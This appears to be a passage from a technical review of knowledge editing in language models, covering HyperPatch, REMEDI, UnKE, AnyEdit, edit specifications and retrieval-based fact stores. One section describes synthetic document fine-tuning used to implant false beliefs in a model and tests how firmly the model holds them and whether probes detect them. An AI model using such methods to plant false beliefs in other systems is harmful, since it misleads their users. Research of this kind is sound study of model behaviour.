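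MQuAKE questions need several steps, but each edited fact has only two participants. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) writes an MQuAKE edit as $(s,r,o\rightarrow o^*)$, the usual replacement of one object. The benchmark therefore doesn't test n-ary facts, which would require an editor to keep three or more participants together.

Chan and colleagues also changed parts of HyperPatch to see which ones mattered. These results, scored in the same way, are for GPT-4o mini after all the edits:

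| Version | False edits | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Full HyperPatch | 69.6 | 93.6 |
| Search network not adapted after edits | 68.5 | 93.5 |
| No phrase comparison to resolve conflicts | 32.2 | 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B splits the questions | 36.4 | 75.8 |
| Triples instead of n-ary facts | 39.7 | 11.0 |
| KeDKG, for comparison | 36.8 | 81.3 |

Adapting the search network, which was meant to correct for drift, added at most about one point. The rules for resolving conflicts and the model that split the questions mattered far more. The version with triples did very badly on real changes, but the triple format alone can't explain this, because KeDKG also stores triples and scored 81.3%.

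The paper's worked example suggests another cause. An edit changes the sport of the club Ciudad de Murcia from soccer to basketball. The triple version adds the new link but keeps the old one, so the model still follows the path from soccer to England and London. HyperPatch removes the old fact and reaches the right answer. A store of triples could do the same by deleting the outdated triple, since every fact in the example has only two participants.

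In *HyperRAG*, Lien and colleagues measured the effect of the format without any edits. Replacing n-ary facts with binary ones lowered the share of questions with a correct answer among the top ten from 40.6% to 36.8%. This loss is much smaller than the one in the HyperPatch experiment, but the two papers, which share most of their authors, use different data.

### Qualified facts in a model's weights

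HyperPatch keeps n-ary facts outside the language model, so it provides no evidence about how a model stores them. Apart from work on dates, no published test seems to have edited a fact with qualifiers into a model's weights. *AKEW* uses qualifiers only to detect changes. Recent studies of weight editing still rely on triples. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), for instance, uses WikiBigEdit, which has more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, each based on a single triple.

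Such a test could, for example, include questions about Keller's degrees. The table lists the correct answers after an edit that moves her law degree from Leeds to York, alongside the answers of a model that wrongly applies the edit to her other degree too.

| Question | Before | Correct result | Edit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Keller earn her bachelor's degree? | Leeds | York | York |
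| Where did she earn her doctorate? | Oslo | Oslo | York |
| Which universities did she attend? | Leeds and Oslo | York and Oslo | York |
| What did she study at York? | Nothing | Law | Law and history |

ROME could produce the last column, because "Ruth Keller earned her bachelor's degree at" and "Ruth Keller earned her doctorate at" share a key. The later layers might still distinguish the degrees, as they seem to do with dates. An editor could also treat the whole phrase "Ruth Keller's bachelor's degree" as the subject, which would give the two degrees different keys. But the edit might fail on prompts that mention her name first and the degree later.

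## Tools that read and write more than triples (2023 to 2026)

To change Ruth Keller's law degree from Leeds to York in a language model, researchers need a writing tool to make the edit and a reading tool to check that the edit worked and left her Oslo doctorate intact. Most of the studies so far paired a writing tool that takes triples, such as ROME, with the simplest reading tool, a list of questions. Since 2023, researchers have also built writing tools that accept phrases, passages and whole descriptions of events, and reading tools that inspect hidden states.

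### One direction for reading and writing

Earlier research found that a linear function can recover many properties of a person or thing from a model's hidden state. One such probe takes the hidden state of an entity, $h_{\text{entity}}$, and the model's own encoding of a phrase such as "plays the oboe", $h_{\text{attr}}$, and estimates the probability that the phrase applies:

$$p=\sigma\big(h_{\text{entity}}^{T}Wh_{\text{attr}}+b\big)$$

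Training determines $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The unit here is a name and a phrase, with no separate relation or object. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as the numeric directions for elevation and population showed.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, therefore trained $W$ and $b$ by their effect on the model's output. Their tool, REMEDI, replaces the hidden state at the last token of the name with

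$$z=h_{\text{entity}}+Wh_{\text{attr}}+b$$

The training used 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, a phrase and a suitable continuation. For instance, if John plays the oboe, "John went to work at" could continue with "the concert hall". The training raises the probability of that continuation, lowers the probability of any previous answer the phrase should replace, and penalizes changes to the words in between.

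These are the CounterFact results for GPT-J. Efficacy and specificity are percentages. "Fit" and "identity" are similarity scores from 0 to 100. "Fit" measures how similar the model's text is to Wikipedia articles about other subjects that have the new attribute, and "identity" measures how similar the model's descriptions of the subject are before and after the edit.

| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Fit | Identity |
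|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI has perfect specificity by design because it leaves the weights unchanged and acts only on the name a user selects. For the same reason, the user has to apply it again for every prompt. Its low identity score is also a drawback, because an edit can change facts about the subject that it should leave alone. After REMEDI changed Leonhard Euler's field from mathematics to opera, for example, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice.

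Some of these side effects are desirable. Hernandez and colleagues also added features to everyday concepts, such as "is made of metal" to "olive". This raised the probability of features that people associate with the new one, such as being shiny, by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when the prompt stated the new feature.

To read with REMEDI, a researcher computes $Wh_{\text{attr}}+b$ for two phrases, such as "is located in London" and "is located in Arizona", and checks which result is more closely aligned with the hidden state for London Bridge. If it is the result for the false phrase, the method predicts that the model will answer wrongly. REMEDI's predictions scored 0.26 for facts from training and 0.24 for facts in the prompt, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The earlier probe scored 0.21 and 0.18, and a classifier trained on examples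 of the model's errors scored 0.93.

REMEDI is therefore much better at writing facts into a model's representations than at reading them out. To read a fact, it also needs the right answer and a plausible wrong one in advance. If the model placed London Bridge in Ohio, comparing London with Arizona would not reveal that error, but an open question might.

### Editing a whole passage

Some questions, such as one about Charles Strachey's contributions to British politics and law, need a paragraph-long answer. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced UnKE, an editor for such answers, and a benchmark called UnKEBench. UnKE does not require the subject to be marked. It first searches for a layer 7 hidden state at the question's last token that would make the model produce the whole paragraph. It then trains all the weights in that layer, including attention, to output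 this state. Two other loss terms keep the states of the question's earlier tokens and of a sample of ordinary text steady.

Deng and colleagues tested whether an edit had worked by comparing the edited model's answer with the target paragraph and by asking separate questions about the paragraph's facts. The table shows the results for Llama 2, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Editor | Similarity, original question | Similarity, reworded question | Separate facts |
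|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 75.9 | 74.5 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 88.1 | 84.6 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 99.6 | 93.1 | 42.5 |
| Paragraph in the prompt | 86.8 | 85.2 | 94.6 |

UnKE taught the model to recite the paragraph almost perfectly, but the model still missed more than half of the separate facts. Deng and colleagues regard the last row as close to cheating, because the model only has to read the answers from its prompt. The row is still a useful control because it shows that the paragraphs contain the answers and that the model can find them there, so the edit must account for most of the missed facts.

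Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, extended this approach to longer texts. They found that changing one hidden state affects later words less and less, so AnyEdit splits the target text into chunks. It changes the hidden state at the last token of each chunk to make the next chunk more probable, given the chunks before it. On UnKEBench with Llama 3, AnyEdit scored 93.0 for word overlap with the target, compared with 30.5 for MEMIT. A second dataset includes poems, computer code, mathematical derivations and chemistry, with entries of up to 458 tokens.

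An edit can now contain any text, but it is scored by how similar the model's output is to that text. A program with one wrong character can score close to 100 and still fail to run, and a derivation with one wrong sign can score just as high. Running the program or checking each step of the derivation would be a better test.

*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* found that models can need the start of a passage to recall what comes later, so a model that recites the whole passage may still miss its separate facts. For example, a model might learn that Messi won the 2022 World Cup from a passage that opens with his date of birth, then fail to recall the win without that opening. In models fine-tuned on a passage, word-overlap scores fell by up to 56% for facts near its end. Adding the text before a fact to the prompt, without the answer, almost fully restored the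 probability of the right answer.

Two obvious remedies didn't work. Training on each sentence separately slightly raised scores on later facts but lowered them on earlier ones, possibly because a sentence that begins with "he" doesn't identify anyone on its own. Training on paraphrases of the passage lowered scores throughout.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. Before any edit, the model predicts later sentences better than earlier ones, even though all the facts are new to it. The pattern remained when they shuffled the sentences, so it comes from position, not from easier facts at the end. Because the earlier text makes later facts easy to guess, training treats them as partly learned. To counter this, they randomly shift the apparent positions of the earlier text during the edit,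 which makes it less useful as a clue. They report gains with five editors on two models.

### Training on thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from a unit larger than a triple, a several-paragraph description of a world in which a claim is true. The description includes background, reasons and consequences, so it can answer questions that a single sentence leaves open. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the description could specify whether a year would still be the same length.

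Slocum and colleagues used a language model to turn a description of each of 24 false claims into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per claim. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared the result with two other ways of inserting the same claims, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into short statements, each with a subject, an old object and a new one.

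They tested what they call belief depth, which has three parts.

**Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally used the claims in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them.

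The variety of the documents mattered. Training on paraphrases of the description instead worked about as well on direct questions but much less well on indirect ones. The scores exclude answers that the judge, another language model, found ambiguous.

**Robustness** is whether the model keeps the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference.

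Firmness is a good sign only if the claim deserves it, since a Bayesian would lose confidence after hearing a strong argument against it.

**Internal representation** is whether the claim looks like a true statement in the model's hidden states. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. It classified most of them as true, whether they were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. But the model easily abandoned prompted claims when challenged, so the probe's classification is not enough to predict how the model will behave.

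They then built a stricter probe. They put 20 false claims and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any direction that separated false from true, testing it each time on a claim left out of the probe's training. The table shows the results for each type of claim after document training.

| Type of claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually held | Missed all of them |
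| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete absorbs methane | Usually held | Detected |
| Absurd | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the unedited model already found many of those claims plausible. The model also doesn't necessarily disbelieve a detected claim. Part of the stricter probe seemed to respond to how ordinary a statement sounded, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than normal web pages.

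AlphaEdit's poor results come partly from the triple format. For example, one statement gave the vote on a 2022 abortion amendment in Kansas as 52% to 48%. If the researchers shortened the subject to "the amendment", the model couldn't connect the result to the right vote. If they kept the full phrase, the hidden state at its last token mixed in too much of the sentence. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement didn't consistently improve its results.

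Training a model on synthetic documents can also make it bring up their content when asked broader questions. For example, a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio brought it up when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and putting a short tag before each synthetic document made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

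### What an edit request should contain

A passage can describe almost anything, but none of these tools requires the user to decide what the edit should change and what it should leave alone, as a specification would. Suppose the public library in Aldport, which opens from Monday to Saturday, posts this notice: "From May 1, 2026, the Aldport Free Library will also open on Sundays, except in August, if the city council approves the money." The table lists what an edit request based on this notice should contain and, for each item, a failure from earlier research that it addresses.

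| Item | Failure it addresses | Entry for the library |
|---|---|---|
| Entity identity | An edit tied to a name can miss an alias or reach a namesake | Aldport Free Library, also "the Free Library", but not the one in Norwick |
| Set operation | An edit that adds an answer can erase the others | Add Sunday to the six existing days |
| Period | After updates, models lost nearly all their answers about the past | From May 1, 2026, with no end date |
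| Source and context | Models came to believe claims from documents labeled false | The library's own notice, about the real world |
| Credence | ROME pushes every new answer toward certainty | 0.9, because the council has yet to vote |
| Exceptions | An edit to "birds can fly" has no way to spare penguins | No Sunday opening in August |
| Consequences | GPT-4 got every changed fact right for only 39% of events | Open seven days a week outside August; the café's Sunday hours are unknown |

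The set operations should include adding, replacing, removing and denying an answer. A procedure would also need items for its steps and branches.

Each entry leads to a test question. All the dates below are Sundays, and the answers are what the model should say while the vote is pending.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Was the library open on April 12, 2026? | No | No |
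| Will it open on May 10, 2026? | No | Probably |
| Will it open on August 9, 2026? | No | No |
| Will it open on May 10 if the council refuses the money? | No | No |
| Does it open on Saturdays? | Yes | Yes |
| Does its café open on Sundays? | No | Unknown |

A model that answered "yes" to every question about Sundays would pass an ordinary efficacy test and fail four of these six questions.

### Why the notice alone is not enough

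One objection is that the specification is unnecessary because the notice already contains nearly all of this information in one sentence. Language models learn from sentences, and every conversion to another format risks losing information, as the attempts to split events into triples showed. On this view, an editor should take the notice as it stands.

The objection is right about the input, since document training, which starts from text, did far better than AlphaEdit did with the same claims in pieces. But a model may not store a condition even when the sentence it is given expresses it. Models edited with UnKE recited paragraphs and then missed most of the facts in them. The words "except in August" come late in the notice, so a model may recall them only after reading the beginning.

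Text also doesn't provide a way to check the result. A model that repeats the notice word for word might still answer "yes" for August 9, and someone has to know to ask about that date. A reader like REMEDI's needs a right answer and a wrong one to compare, which the specification lists but the notice doesn't. No reader described here could confirm the credence of 0.9, because the probes sort statements into true and false.

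For a single edit, it would be enough for a careful tester to write the same six questions straight from the notice. With thousands of edits, fixed items let a tester see that an editor handles periods well and exceptions badly. But the items take time to fill in, and some, such as the credence, require judgment. It would be reasonable to write the edits with text and generate the tests from the specification.

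### Keeping the facts outside

The library could instead put the notice in a database outside the model and have a program retrieve it when someone asks about opening hours. The text stays intact, with its date and source, and a person can delete it. But the database needs a method for identifying which entries concern the same fact and which is current.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. For example, a store might contain both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about his current team resembles both equally. The table shows the percentage of 468 test questions for which each store returned the current fact first. In the last column, entries after the first used a short form of the name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

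| How the store handles a new entry | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, ranks by similarity | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| Keeps everything, puts the newest close match first | 92.5 | 73.7 |
| Overwrites if the exact name matches | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Overwrites if the spelling is similar | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Overwrites with perfect matching | 97.9 | 82.7 |

When questions used full names, the first store returned an outdated fact for 53% of them. Exact matching solved that problem but failed almost completely on short forms, so the store had the same trouble with aliases that ROME has when it edits weights. Applying the similar-spelling match to both the question and the entries, while keeping every version, raised the score on short forms to 83.1%.

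Even when a store returns the right entry first, old versions listed after it can mislead a language model. Murshed compared two stores that gave the same first result for every question and differed only in whether old versions followed it. When the entries showed no dates, a language model reading the results was 65.6 percentage points less accurate with the old versions present. Overwriting old entries avoids this confusion but loses the team Sagan rode for before. Keeping the old entry and marking it as out of date would preserve both that team and when he rode for it.

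The model can also misuse a correct entry. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, gave five models notes that contradicted what they had learned in training. A model whose weights held the old fact repeated it in up to 46% of answers, even with the correct note in its prompt. On CounterFact, models applied a note to the wrong subject in 5% to 24% of cases, and combining the note with a weight edit raised this to as much as 49%. When the store kept both versions of a revised fact, one model gave the old version in 53% of its answers.

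Zhao and Wu therefore keep the content of each memory in text and use changes inside the model only to control when the text applies. A ROME-style key for the subject determines whether a question concerns the memory. If it does, the system shows the note and adds a vector that makes the model more likely to follow it. Otherwise, it withholds the note and adds a vector that favors the model's own answer. The rate at which the model repeated the old fact fell to 1.5% or less in every setting they tested. Without the note, the model answered only 1.7% of the questions correctly, the same as before, so the vectors don't carry the facts. But the key still comes from the subject's name, so a question that uses an unfamiliar nickname might not trigger the memory.
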